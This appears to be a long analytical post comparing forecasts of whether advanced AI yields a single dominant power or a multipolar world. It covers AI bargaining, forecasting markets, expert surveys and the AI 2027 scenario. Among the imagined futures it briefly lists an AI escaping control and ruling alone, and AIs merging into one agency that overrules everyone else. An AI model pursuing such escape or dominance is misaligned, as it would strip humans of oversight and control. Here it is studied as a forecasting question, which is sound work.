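A commenter on the draft expected that the more realistic a model was, the more it would favour the leader, because the leader could do more with its information and resources than simply attack or defend. For instance, it could slow its rival's research without trying to defeat it, which would lengthen the lag and make a later attack more likely to succeed.

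This is plausible, but a more realistic model would also give the runner-up more options. It could steal the leader's work, ask a government for protection or start with defences built by its human developers. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommended giving AIs such defences from the start, because automatic repair of software flaws would protect people as well as rival AIs. Nobody has shown that the leader's extra options outweigh everyone else's.

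The same commenter questioned the assumption that AIs cannot bargain. Both sides lose resources by fighting, so both could gain from a settlement that reflects their strength. If the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning resources worth 100, and each side would lose 10 in a fight, the leader can expect 70 from fighting and the runner-up 10. Any division that gives the leader between 70 and 90 is better for both than fighting.

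Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubted that such a deal would last. They relied on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational states may go to war if they have private information they are tempted to misrepresent, or if they cannot commit to an agreement. A leader that had received concessions would be stronger and could still gain by attacking, so the runner-up would have no reason to offer any. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein made an exception for AIs designed to tell the truth and keep their promises.

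They thought reliable agreements would make a multipolar outcome more likely, because a leader might prefer trade to war. The commenter concluded nearly the opposite. AIs that could make unbreakable agreements might combine their goals, with more weight for those of the stronger side, and act as one agency from then on. Both could be right about the same deal. Nobody would have been conquered, but if the merged agency could overrule everyone else, it would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. The outcome would then be unipolar in a way that can't be predicted from the attack and defence times.

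It is unclear whether AIs could make such agreements. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein argued that failures of information and commitment are especially likely between AIs and humans, partly because people find it hard to measure what an AI can do or to interpret how it works. Two AIs might understand each other better, particularly if they could read each other's code, as Duettmann suggested. But a program that can copy itself might break a promise and escape punishment more easily than a person or a state. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* assumes fully credible commitments and no private information, the reverse of what Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assumed, though its author expects real AIs to fall short of both conditions.

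## Forecasting platforms: Metaculus and Manifold on a singleton

Each estimate so far came from one or two people, usually with a supporting argument. Forecasting platforms collect probabilities from anyone who wants to take part. On Metaculus, users enter forecasts and earn points for accuracy, and the site combines the forecasts into a community prediction. On Manifold, users bet with play money called mana, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Three questions on these sites concern dominance, and their probabilities in late 2025 were 33, 6 and 64 percent.

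### The questions and their values

The 33 percent figure comes from the Metaculus question *Will transformative AI result in a singleton (as opposed to a multipolar world)?* (2023). Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Metaculus will accept forecasts until the start of 2035 and plans to settle the question in 2050. From October 2024 to February 2025, Metaculus showed 50 percent, with the middle half of the forecasts between 17 and 74 percent.

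The 6 percent figure comes from Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world economy* (2024). It is part of Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) series, in which questions assume, unless otherwise stated, that AGI does not cause human extinction.

The 64 percent is the probability on Manifold's market *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*. The rest of the title adds that this superintelligence will become a singleton, but the full question requires only that it become "more powerful than any single government". The market's creator will decide the result, taking into account clarifications from Jacy Anthis, the social scientist who made the original prediction. Because the market can stay open until 2300, someone else may well have to decide it.

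| Question | Earlier values | Latest value | Scheduled resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton (Metaculus) | 50 percent, 54 forecasters, October 2024 to February 2025 | 33 percent, 59 forecasters, November 2025 | January 2050 |
| One company dominates the world economy (Metaculus) | 7 percent, 54 forecasters, December 2024; 3 percent, 58 forecasters, July 2025 | 6 percent, 70 forecasters, November 2025 | January 2036 |
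| One superintelligence outgrows every government (Manifold) | 64 percent, about 18 traders, April 2025 | 64 percent, about 18 traders, December 2025 | By 2300 |

Anthis's own probability is higher than the market's. In *My Answers to the Big Questions*, a page he still updates, Anthis (2021) started at 65 percent, rose to 70 in February 2023 and has been at 75 since November 2024. He attributed both increases to expecting AGI sooner. He did not explain why an earlier AGI would favour a single winner, though Duettmann's point that small actors need time to catch up would be one reason. When he moved his median date for AGI from 2036 to 2032 in March 2026, he kept his probability at 75 percent. He warns that he is not an expert on most of the page's topics and does not argue for his answers there.

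The market is hardly an independent check on Anthis, since he was betting "yes" himself and the total staked was only 321 mana, about a third of a new Manifold user's starting balance. The price and total were the same in April 2025 as in December, so it seems that nobody bet in between.

### Three different events

A single AI, a single world order and a single dominant company could each exist without the other two. The table applies the questions to five imagined futures, using Bostrom's definition of "singleton".

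| Future | Singleton? | One company dominates the economy? | One superintelligence outgrows every government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI escapes control and rules alone before any rival exists | Yes | No | Yes |
| A government seizes the only superintelligence and rules the world with it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Countries with several superintelligences form a world government | Yes | No | No |
| The first superintelligence outgrows every government, but a second appears in time to check it | No | Perhaps | Yes |
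| One company earns most of the world's income but still obeys governments, and its rivals have superintelligences too | No | Yes | Probably not |

The fourth future is based on Anthis's explanation of his prediction in the market's comments. By his account, the answer is "yes" if the first superintelligence becomes more powerful than any single government before anyone creates a second, whatever happens afterwards. This requires less than world domination, because an AI stronger than the United States might still be weaker than the United States, China and Europe together. But it is narrower than a singleton in one respect, because a treaty among several powers would not count.

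The numbers are compatible under their definitions, but that doesn't mean any one person believes all of them. Someone who accepted both 64 and 33 percent would have to give at least 31 percent to futures like the fourth, in which one AI outgrows every government and no singleton follows. That is nearly half of the futures in which an AI outgrows every government. A person could hold this view, but a simpler explanation for much of the gap is that different people answered, and that Manifold's few traders included the man who made the prediction.

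The company question is much narrower. Its deadline is five years after AGI, whereas the singleton question runs to 2050. It also excludes human extinction and futures in which a state or an uncontrolled AI wins. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave an 87 percent chance that the group that develops the first AGI would be part of a for-profit corporation, and an 11 percent chance that it would be part of a government project. So they expected a company to develop AGI first, but very few expected one to dominate the economy.

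Another forecast in the same series helps to explain this. The median estimate of world economic growth after AGI, from only 35 forecasters, was 7.4 percent a year. At that rate, world output grows by about 43 percent in five years. A company that captured all of that growth would have only 30 percent of the world economy, and would have to take existing business from others to get more. This growth rate would also not meet Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which requires world output to double in four years.

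Forecasters also seem to expect governments to stay stronger than companies. In November 2025, 59 forecasters gave a 6 percent chance of a "yes" to *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power* (will_aldred, 2024), though becoming a military power sounds much easier than dominating the world economy. At that time, Metaculus forecasters gave a 20 percent chance that the US government would take control of an American AI company or project before 2029.

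In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, judges that a company is less likely than a country to outgrow the rest of the world, but that it is still "strikingly plausible" that one would. This need not conflict with the 6 percent chance that one company will be running the world economy within five years. Many people could find 6 percent alarmingly high, and Forethought did not set a five-year deadline. None of the three platform questions is about a single country, although Christiano thought dominance by a single country was the most believable case.

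### Why the fall from 50 to 33 percent means little

Between February and November 2025, the number of people forecasting on the singleton question rose from 54 to 59. A community prediction based on the median can change a lot when a few people join, especially if opinion is split. Suppose 27 people say 33 percent and 27 say 67 percent, which puts the median at 50. If five newcomers then say 33 percent, the median drops to 33, although nobody has changed their mind.

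The real forecasts were more spread out than this, and Metaculus gives more weight to recent ones. But the middle half ran from 17 to 74 percent, so the 50 percent did not reflect a consensus. The fall could be due to the newcomers, a few existing forecasters who updated their answers, or both. Some forecasters may have been reacting to the growing number of companies with advanced models, but we can't tell from the totals.

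The company question shows how unstable forecasts from such small samples are. On Metaculus, its value fell from 7 percent to 3 percent in the first half of 2025 and was back at 6 percent by November. All three values were within the range of the middle half of forecasts in December 2024, which ran from 2 to 16 percent.

Forecasts also depend on who takes part. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, compared his forecasting group, Samotsvety, with the forecasters chosen for the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risk. Members of both groups had good records on short-term questions, but Samotsvety expected considerably more technological change from AI. If selection makes that much difference among proven forecasters, it could easily affect the forecast of 59 volunteers who chose to answer a question about singletons.

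### What distant deadlines do to incentives

Forecasters improve by making predictions, checking the results and adjusting. On a question that resolves in 2050, they can't do this in time. Sempere also worried that habits which earn good scores on short-term questions, such as assuming that things will change more slowly than people think, do harm on long-term ones. In his example, a catastrophe has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. The first one takes 50 years on average to occur, and until then a forecaster who always says 0 percent will have a better record than one who correctly says 2 percent.

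There is little evidence about how accurate forecasts this long are. Sempere quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research found that the accuracy of expert political predictions declined towards chance about five years out. In a more encouraging later study, experts who forecast slow-moving features of world politics 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so 0 is perfect and always forecasting 50 percent scores 0.25. But slow-moving features are much easier to forecast, and a singleton would be about as large a change in world politics as possible.

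Even forecasters with accurate opinions have a reason to misreport them if the reward is worth less in some outcomes. Sempere's example is a question about whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth. Anyone who correctly answers "yes" wins a prize after prizes have lost most of their value, so forecasters have an incentive to answer "no". The same incentive affects forecasts about a singleton if its arrival would make points, money or reputation worthless.

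The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of a singleton is *p*, and a reward in a world with a singleton is worth only a fraction *w* of what it would be worth otherwise. Under a scoring rule that normally rewards honesty, her best answer is

*q* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

If she believes 50 percent and expects points to be worth half as much under a singleton, she should report 33 percent. If they would be worth nothing, she should report zero. The first example matches the fall on Metaculus only by coincidence, since nothing suggests that forecasters became more cynical during 2025. Many people on the site probably answer honestly out of interest, even though the formula shows that the scoring system gives them no reason to.

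The main problem for traders is the long wait for the market to resolve. Someone who agrees with Anthis's 75 percent and buys "yes" on Manifold at 64 can expect a profit of 17 percent. That is 1.6 percent a year if the market resolves after ten years, and about 0.06 percent a year if it resolves in 2300. Traders can sell earlier, but only if somebody wants to buy. Another Manifold market, *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass*, has a resolution date in 2150. Its creator noted that both this date and the 2050 date of a similar Metaculus question were "too late for profit-seeking bets".

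The creator of Manifold's *Which AI future will we get* called it "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market" and planned to use the market's own probabilities as a guide when resolving it. Traders would then profit from guessing what other traders will believe, whether or not those beliefs are true.

The company question is due to resolve sooner but may not resolve on time. In October 2026, Metaculus's median date for the first general AI was November 2030. Five years after that is November 2035, less than two months before the question's scheduled resolution. The forecast therefore implies a nearly even chance that general AI will arrive too late for the question to be answered by the deadline. Metaculus also gave a 25% chance that general AI would arrive after October 2036, when the question will already have closed.

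The condition about extinction creates a further difficulty, because it excludes more futures for some forecasters than for others. Will Aldred, who organised the series, wrote in *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus* that he put the chance of doom at around 60 percent. The company question may be about a minority of possible futures for someone with that view, but it covers nearly all of them for the 168 people who gave extinction within five years of AGI a 1 percent chance. Aldred advised readers to accept the community prediction on short-term geopolitical questions, but to look at forecasters' reasoning before putting much weight on some of the long-term ones. By late 2025 the company question had 70 forecasters and one comment, so there was almost no reasoning to look at. The series also had no prize money.

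Sempere discussed the partial solution of asking forecasters what another group will predict a year from now. Forecasters get a result quickly, and if the later group is well informed, its answer is a reasonable stand-in for the truth. But each extra step adds work and distance from the real question, and a later group that shares the first group's biases will reward them. Sempere also listed, among questions that are hard to define, whether an AI start-up will have powers like those of a world government. Better incentives would not fix that problem.

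### No question about dominance at a given takeoff speed

Neither Metaculus nor Manifold appears to have a question about dominance that assumes a particular takeoff speed. An informal online poll from 2020 came fairly close. Respondents estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe under each result of Christiano's test. They also estimated the probability that a single AGI or AGI project would achieve a decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's sense, but without assuming any of those results. The 115 answers to that question combined to about 62 percent, nearly twice Metaculus's latest figure for a singleton. The respondents were mostly people already interested in the risks of AI, and an actor could have such an advantage without using it.

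Metaculus has a separate forecast of takeoff speed. In October 2026, the median forecast from 357 forecasters was 28.1 months from weak AGI to superintelligence, with half of the probability between 8.45 and 117 months. A takeoff of 28 months would be moderate by Bostrom's definition, but the Metaculus period starts earlier than his takeoff does, because weak AGI has to pass only a limited set of tests.

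This forecast fits poorly with others on the site. Adding its 28 months to the median date for weak AGI, September 2027, puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians don't strictly add up like this, different people answered each question, and the general AI question also requires some skill with robots. Still, it would be strange to expect superintelligence before general AI, so combining several Metaculus forecasts is risky.

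Even if we trust the takeoff forecast, we can't tell from the 33 percent how much forecasters think speed matters. The next table shows two invented forecasters who both accept Metaculus's probabilities for the length of takeoff and arrive at 33 percent for a singleton overall.

| Time from weak AGI to superintelligence | Probability | Singleton, if speed is irrelevant | Singleton, if speed matters a lot |
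|---|---|---|---|
| Under 8.45 months | 25 percent | 33 percent | 80 percent |
| 8.45 to 117 months | 50 percent | 33 percent | 22 percent |
| Over 117 months | 25 percent | 33 percent | 8 percent |

Metaculus could estimate how takeoff speed affects the chance of a singleton by asking two questions, one assuming a takeoff of less than a year and the other a longer one, and cancelling the question whose assumption turned out to be false. Forecasters would have even less incentive to work on these questions than they do now, because they would know that one of the two would not be scored.

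Anthis also gives a 70 percent chance that takeoff will be slower than the midpoint of the "soft" and "hard" positions in the debates of 2021. Even if every faster takeoff ended with one superintelligence outgrowing all governments, those cases would contribute only 30 of his 75 percentage points. At least 45 must therefore come from slower takeoffs, so his probability given a slower takeoff is at least roughly 64 percent (45/70). The match with the Manifold price is a coincidence. By the same arithmetic, his probability given a faster takeoff could be anywhere from 17 to 100 percent, so the calculation does not show whether he thinks speed matters.

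His forecast of the time between AGI and superintelligence would be a more precise measure of speed, but he reports it in contradictory ways. In his main table, he gives a 77 percent chance that the gap will be less than a year. In his change log, he gives 77 percent as the earlier chance that the gap will be at least a year, which he lowered to 67 percent in March 2026.

The 64 percent is more than twice the minimum Kokotajlo gave in 2019 for a takeoff lasting one to ten years. But Kokotajlo's figure was for an advantage large enough to take over the world, while Anthis's AI only has to be stronger than the strongest government.

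## Expert surveys: the Council on Foreign Relations and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Survey organisers can choose whom they ask, unlike forecasting platforms, but experts on AI or world politics often have no record of accurate forecasting. In the spring of 2026, foreign policy experts forecast how many actors would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, and a separate panel forecast the effects of slow and rapid AI progress. Both forecasts are relevant to parts of the question of whether one actor will be able to overrule everyone else, though neither addresses it directly.

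### A few developers or dozens?

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, ran its survey from 30 April to 16 June 2026. It emailed its individual and corporate members and the members of the Council of Councils, an international network of foreign policy institutes. It received 362 responses, but only 237 answered every section. About 84 percent of respondents were based in North America, and 41 percent of those who gave their age were 65 or older. Nearly three-quarters considered themselves familiar with international relations, and 39 percent with technical developments in AI.

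CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order* questionnaire asked how concentrated or diffused the ability to build frontier AI, the most advanced AI of its time, would be by 2035. Respondents answered on a slider from 0 to 100. One end was labeled as two or three actors able to build frontier AI, and the other as dozens of actors that could each do so independently.

Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that 46 percent of respondents expected concentration and 54 percent expected diffusion. With so few respondents, that is close to an even split. Most answers clustered towards one end of the slider or the other. Only 10 percent fell between 40 and 60, half as many as if the answers had been spread evenly.

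The percentages make the forecasts look more precise than they were. CFR labelled only the ends of the slider, and the 46 and 54 percent are the shares of answers on each half. A respondent who expected eight frontier developers had to guess where eight belonged, and was then counted as expecting either dozens of actors or only two or three. The slider also had no good place for someone who thought three developers and thirty developers equally likely, because the middle would have averaged the two into an intermediate number that she did not expect.

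Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, think the clusters probably reflect two views of the technology. One is that bigger models trained with more data and computing power will keep getting reliably better, which would keep the frontier too expensive for all but a few developers. The other is that new algorithms or chips will make frontier models small and cheap, which would let many more developers build them. Brandt and Segal also suggest that respondents may have understood "diffusion" differently. CFR told them to consider the 2035 frontier, but some may have been thinking of today's models, which far more organisations will be able to build by then.

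Younger respondents were much more likely to expect concentration. It was expected by 61 percent of the 65 people aged 35 to 49, 53 percent of the 64 aged 50 to 64, and 32 percent of the 95 aged 65 or older. If the three age groups had been the same size, the overall figure would have been about 49 percent instead of 46. Two possible explanations, both guesses, are that older people have watched more technologies spread from a few countries to many and that younger people know more about what it costs to train a model. Age accounts for only part of the disagreement, since each group was itself divided.

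### The concentrated end is still multipolar

The 46 percent is not an estimate of how likely one actor is to dominate, because even the most concentrated answer describes a multipolar world, in which two or three actors at the frontier can check one another. A respondent who expected a single winner had to put the slider in the same place as someone who expected a lasting balance between the United States and China.

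It isn't an upper limit on that probability either. Dozens of organisations might be able to build frontier models in 2035 while one of them had so many more computers that it could overrule the rest. The word "actor" is also ambiguous here, since three American companies would count as concentration whether they competed as equals or the US government directed them all.

In a later question that bears more directly on dominance, CFR asked respondents to choose the most likely state of frontier AI in 2035. They could choose American dominance with China significantly behind, or the reverse. The other options were a US–China duopoly far ahead of everyone else, a duopoly with several other states close behind, "genuine multipolarity" with at least five actors at or near the frontier, and an open answer. Brandt and Segal's written account of the results does not give the percentages for these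 answers.

Those percentages would in any case be hard to compare with the estimates from Bostrom or Kokotajlo, because China could be significantly behind in AI and still have nuclear weapons, a huge economy and enough capable AI to resist American demands. Respondents also chose only the description they thought most likely. If they all gave a 40 percent chance to a duopoly far ahead of the rest and a 30 percent chance to American dominance, American dominance would get no votes.

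When CFR asked who would be behind a binding international agreement on AI if one emerged by 2035, respondents most often chose a deal between the United States and China. This is only weak evidence that they expected both countries to still matter a great deal by then, because a country that had fallen behind might be especially keen to sign.

Three-quarters of respondents also thought that non-state actors would gain leverage relative to states, and almost 70 percent thought that AI labs and large technology firms would gain the most. Brandt and Segal describe this as power shifting from states to labs. But a company can gain leverage and still be far weaker than a government, so these answers are compatible with the Metaculus forecast that one AI company is unlikely to dominate the world economy.

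Economic gains may be concentrated even if technical capability is not. About 68 percent of respondents expected the productivity gains from AI to go mainly to advanced economies or a small number of private actors, although 54 percent expected many developers at the frontier. If the shares were the same among people who answered both questions, at least 22 percent of them expected both.

A second slider, on governance, ran from all major countries following common AI rules with some means of enforcement to each having its own competing framework. More than 80 percent of respondents were on the fragmented half. Governments would have to give up far more to form a world government than to agree on AI rules, so most respondents presumably thought a singleton formed by treaty was very unlikely by 2035. They could still have expected one country or AI to become a singleton by force.

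At least a quarter of respondents must have expected both concentrated capability and fragmented governance, because the two shares add up to more than 126 percent. CFR called this combination "contested hegemony". Its definition requires only a few actors and no common rules, not one dominant power with challengers, as the name suggests.

### Events that would change the balance

CFR also asked respondents how each of seven events would affect their estimates if it happened within three years. The table gives the reported effects on the number of actors at the frontier.

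| Event | Most common expectations |
|---|---|
| A government nationalises a leading AI lab | Concentration (more than 60 percent) |
| AI causes a serious accident or security incident | Concentration (more than 60 percent) |
| The United States and China come into conflict | Concentration (53 percent) |
| Countries adopt a binding treaty on AI | Concentration (43 percent) |
| Large protests against AI break out | Little effect (54 percent), diffusion (25 percent), concentration (22 percent) |
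| An openly released model matches the frontier | Diffusion (more than 65 percent) |
| A coalition of countries in the Global South trains its own frontier models | Diffusion (more than 65 percent) |

"Concentration" covers quite different futures here. Brandt and Segal suggest that a conflict would lead Washington and Beijing to invest more in AI and guard their advances more closely. That would leave two well-protected national programmes, fewer actors than today but not a single winner. They think respondents may have imagined a treaty like those of Cold War arms control, which would also limit the number of developers but preserve a balance between them. Nationalisation could do more to produce a single winner if it let one government combine the computers and staff of several companies, though rival governments might do the same.

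None of the seven events is a change in the speed of AI progress, so the answers don't show whether the experts thought a fast takeoff would favour one actor.

### Forecasts under slow and rapid progress

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, collects forecasts under different assumptions about progress. The panel has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. It also includes 60 superforecasters, who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public. Each month the institute sends out questions on a theme such as robotics, AI research, or security and geopolitics. Forecasters explain their reasoning, and the institute plans to continue until 2028 to see who was right.

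LEAP records each person's uncertainty, such as a one-in-four chance that a number will be above some level, whereas CFR's slider records only a single position. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty, both of which an average can hide.

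For some questions, the Forecasting Research Institute describes two possible states of AI in 2030 and asks for a forecast under each. Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. Under rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from the panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question was about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

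| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08 percent | 1 percent |
| 2050 | 1 percent | 5 percent |
| 2100 | 2 percent | 10 percent |

Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written explanations that faster progress was riskier because policymakers and society would have less time to adapt. Bostrom's argument about a single winner is similar, except that the leader's rivals run out of time.

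The gap between the columns for 2030 reflects both how fast AI is improving and whether it is already very powerful by then. If AI is still an assistant in 2030, it has little ability to kill a tenth of humanity by that date, however fast it is improving. A question about dominance by a fixed date would have the same problem. Later deadlines reduce this problem because AI has more time to become powerful in both cases.

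LEAP's scenarios also describe how capable AI is on a certain date, not how long takeoff lasts. If AI matched the best humans in 2030 but took another 25 years to go far beyond them, LEAP would count this as rapid progress, but Bostrom would call it a slow takeoff. If AI were still an assistant in 2030, then reached human level in 2036 and became superintelligent a week later, LEAP would count this as slow progress, even though the takeoff was fast. A LEAP forecast under rapid progress is therefore not a forecast for a fast takeoff, although the two measures may well be correlated.

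### Authoritarian states are not the same as one ruler

The ninth-wave result closest to dominance is about democracy. The Economist Intelligence Unit's annual democracy index classifies two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Without any assumption about AI progress, the median expert expected about the same number in 2040. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of the eight democracies would become authoritarian, bringing the total to four or more, and a 5 percent chance that the total would be five or more.

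Forecasters who expected more authoritarian states argued that rapid progress would improve the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. But the two published findings are hard to compare, because one is the number of authoritarian states the median expert expected without assuming rapid progress, and the other is the chance of an unusually high number if progress is rapid. An expert can expect two authoritarian states and still give some chance to four. To measure the effect of rapid progress, we would need the chance of four or more both with and without that assumption.

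The question measures how power is distributed within countries. Four authoritarian governments with strong armies and their own AI could check one another for decades, so a world with more dictatorships can still be multipolar. A democracy could also gain a decisive advantage over every other country while remaining a democracy at home. The count of dictatorships in 2040 would then be unchanged, or might fall if the winner forced other countries to hold elections.

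The two kinds of concentration may still be connected. Kokotajlo imagined a company capturing the American government and then using the country's lead against the rest of the world. A democracy that had turned authoritarian might be more willing to use such a lead. The 25 percent estimate covers at most the domestic half of that scenario, and because it requires two democracies to turn authoritarian, it would not count a future in which only the United States did.

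### What the 23 percent means

In early LEAP results, the average expert predicted that 23 percent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in December 2030 as the closest match to reality, and that 28 percent would choose the slow one. The institute first reported these figures as the chances of each scenario occurring by 2030. It corrected the wording after readers pointed out the mistake in November 2025.

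An expected share of votes and a probability can be far apart. Let *p* be an expert's probability that progress will be rapid, *a* the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid" if it is, and *b* the share she expects to choose it if it isn't. The share she expects overall is

expected share = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

The table shows four experts who would all answer 23 percent.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" otherwise | Probability of rapid progress |
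|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0 percent | 23 percent |
| 60 percent | 0 percent | 38 percent |
| 80 percent | 10 percent | 19 percent |
| 60 percent | 20 percent | 8 percent |

Some experts may also have given the result they thought most likely instead of an average over all possible results. Someone who saw a 40 percent chance of a nearly unanimous vote for "rapid", and otherwise expected almost no votes for it, could reasonably have answered close to zero. Panelists will also choose the closest description, so they might choose "rapid" even if AI falls well short of it. The 23 percent therefore can't be used as the probability of rapid progress when combining conditional forecasts.

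The institute avoided this problem when it asked about AGI in a later wave. It asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year this would happen if it did. That event either happens or doesn't, so a probability makes sense. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median forecast of 2050, two decades later than the Metaculus median for general AI.

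There is good reason to think 2050 is too late, because expert forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best system would solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. In a September 2025 paper, the institute had found that subject experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other standard tests of AI.

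This early miss and the earlier findings give a reason to prefer the panel's conditional forecasts to its unconditional ones, though one miss does not discredit a panel that has made hundreds of forecasts. An expert who expects AI to improve too slowly will give too much weight to slow progress in any overall forecast. This mistake matters much less if she is told to assume rapid progress, though she may still misjudge what would follow.

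### Safety leaders, security officials and AI researchers

People who work on AI risk tend to expect AGI much earlier than the LEAP panel does. In February 2026, 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, answered a survey and agreed to make their answers public. Their median date for AGI, defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90 percent of the roles in the 2025 economy, was 2033. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent.

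Like Christiano's estimates of an AI takeover, that figure doesn't distinguish one winner from many. If one group of people used AI to rule everyone else forever, some respondents might count that as human disempowerment, while others might not, since humans would still be in charge.

The same respondents were worried about such a group. When the organisers asked which risks deserved more resources, 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more devoted to the risk of takeover by humans using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state. On average, they wanted slightly less devoted to the risk of takeover by misaligned AI. These answers reflect views about neglect as well as danger, since someone could consider an AI takeover more likely but believe that enough people were already working on it. Before answering, some respondents had also read essays arguing for more work on human takeovers, and the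 organisers had chosen whom to invite.

American national security specialists expect similar dates. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 of them, mostly current or former government employees, between April and July 2026. Their median date for AGI was 2032, and they expected superintelligence about five years later, although 20 respondents thought it would never follow. A five-year takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's definition, and he thought a moderate takeoff could produce either one winner or several.

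Of these specialists, 54 percent thought AI would make escalation with China more likely, and 7 percent thought it would make it less likely. Several of those who chose neither answer said the effect would depend partly on which country had the advantage. One respondent doubted that the race at the frontier would decide the outcome, and suggested that it might matter more whose models other countries' governments, armies and businesses came to rely on. A country could gain a great deal of influence this way without having the most capable AI, but its customers might be able to switch suppliers.

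The specialists also estimated the chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. Their median estimate was 33 percent, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent. This figure, too, covers both a single AI and many AIs.

The largest surveys of AI researchers are best known for their estimates of when AGI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares a survey published in 2018, whose median estimate was 2061, with one that Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, whose median was 2047. The review leaves open whether researchers were responding to real progress or following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. It also warns that answers can depend on how questions are worded, who is surveyed and what numbers respondents have just seen.

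An older and smaller survey did ask about takeoff speed. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) is a reissue of a study by the philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom, who collected the answers in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching that point, and within 30 years. The median estimates were 10 and 75 percent. Among the most-cited AI researchers, they were 5 and 50 percent.

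Averages are more useful than medians here because they can be subtracted. On average, respondents gave a 19 percent chance to a takeoff of up to two years, 43 percent to one of between two and 30 years, and 38 percent to a longer one or none. The first range includes Bostrom's fast takeoff and the shorter moderate ones, so researchers at the time gave a takeoff of days less than a 19 percent chance.

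Müller and Bostrom next asked whether the long-run effect on humanity would be good or bad, but not how many actors would control the machines. None of the survey results from 2012 to 2026 described here gives the probability that one actor will be able to overrule all others, or shows how that probability would change with the length of takeoff. Experts have estimated the speed of takeoff, the number of frontier developers and the risk of losing control, but even if all these estimates were accurate, the chance that one actor dominates could still be high or low.

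## AI 2027 and other scenario exercises

Surveys can show how many experts expect a few developers to lead, but not how one of them would overpower the rest. Scenario writers try to work that out step by step. They choose a starting lead and a pace of research, then ask who would hold power a few months or years later. The best-known example is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, as AI research is automated, and it has two alternative endings.

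### From automated research to two contenders

In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain starts three to nine months ahead of its competitors. It builds AI mainly to speed up its own research and keeps its best models to itself. AI 2027 measures the speedup with a multiplier, which is the pace of algorithmic research with AI divided by the pace without it. With a multiplier of 1.5, a week of research with AI produces as much progress as a week and a half without it.

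| Date in the story | What OpenBrain's best AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Write code for well-defined tasks | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Nearly match top experts at research engineering | 3 |
| March 2027 | Outperform any human programmer | 4 |
| June 2027 | Do most of the company's research | 10 |
| September 2027 | Outperform any human AI researcher | 50 |

The multiplier grows much more slowly than the AI workforce. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its model, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, but research goes only four times as fast because the copies don't have enough computing power to test their ideas. The multiplier also applies only to better algorithms, which account for about half of ordinary AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress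 about fivefold.

In July 2027 the other American companies release AIs that approach what OpenBrain had in January, which puts them about six months behind. If each multiplier in the table applies until the next one, OpenBrain did as much algorithmic research in those six months as would ordinarily take about 28 months. The other companies have not fallen further behind in clock time, but OpenBrain's lead in ideas has grown because its own AIs produce most of its discoveries and it doesn't share them. Kokotajlo had missed this distinction between clock time and ideas in 2019. The trailing companies ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but by then it has the President's support.

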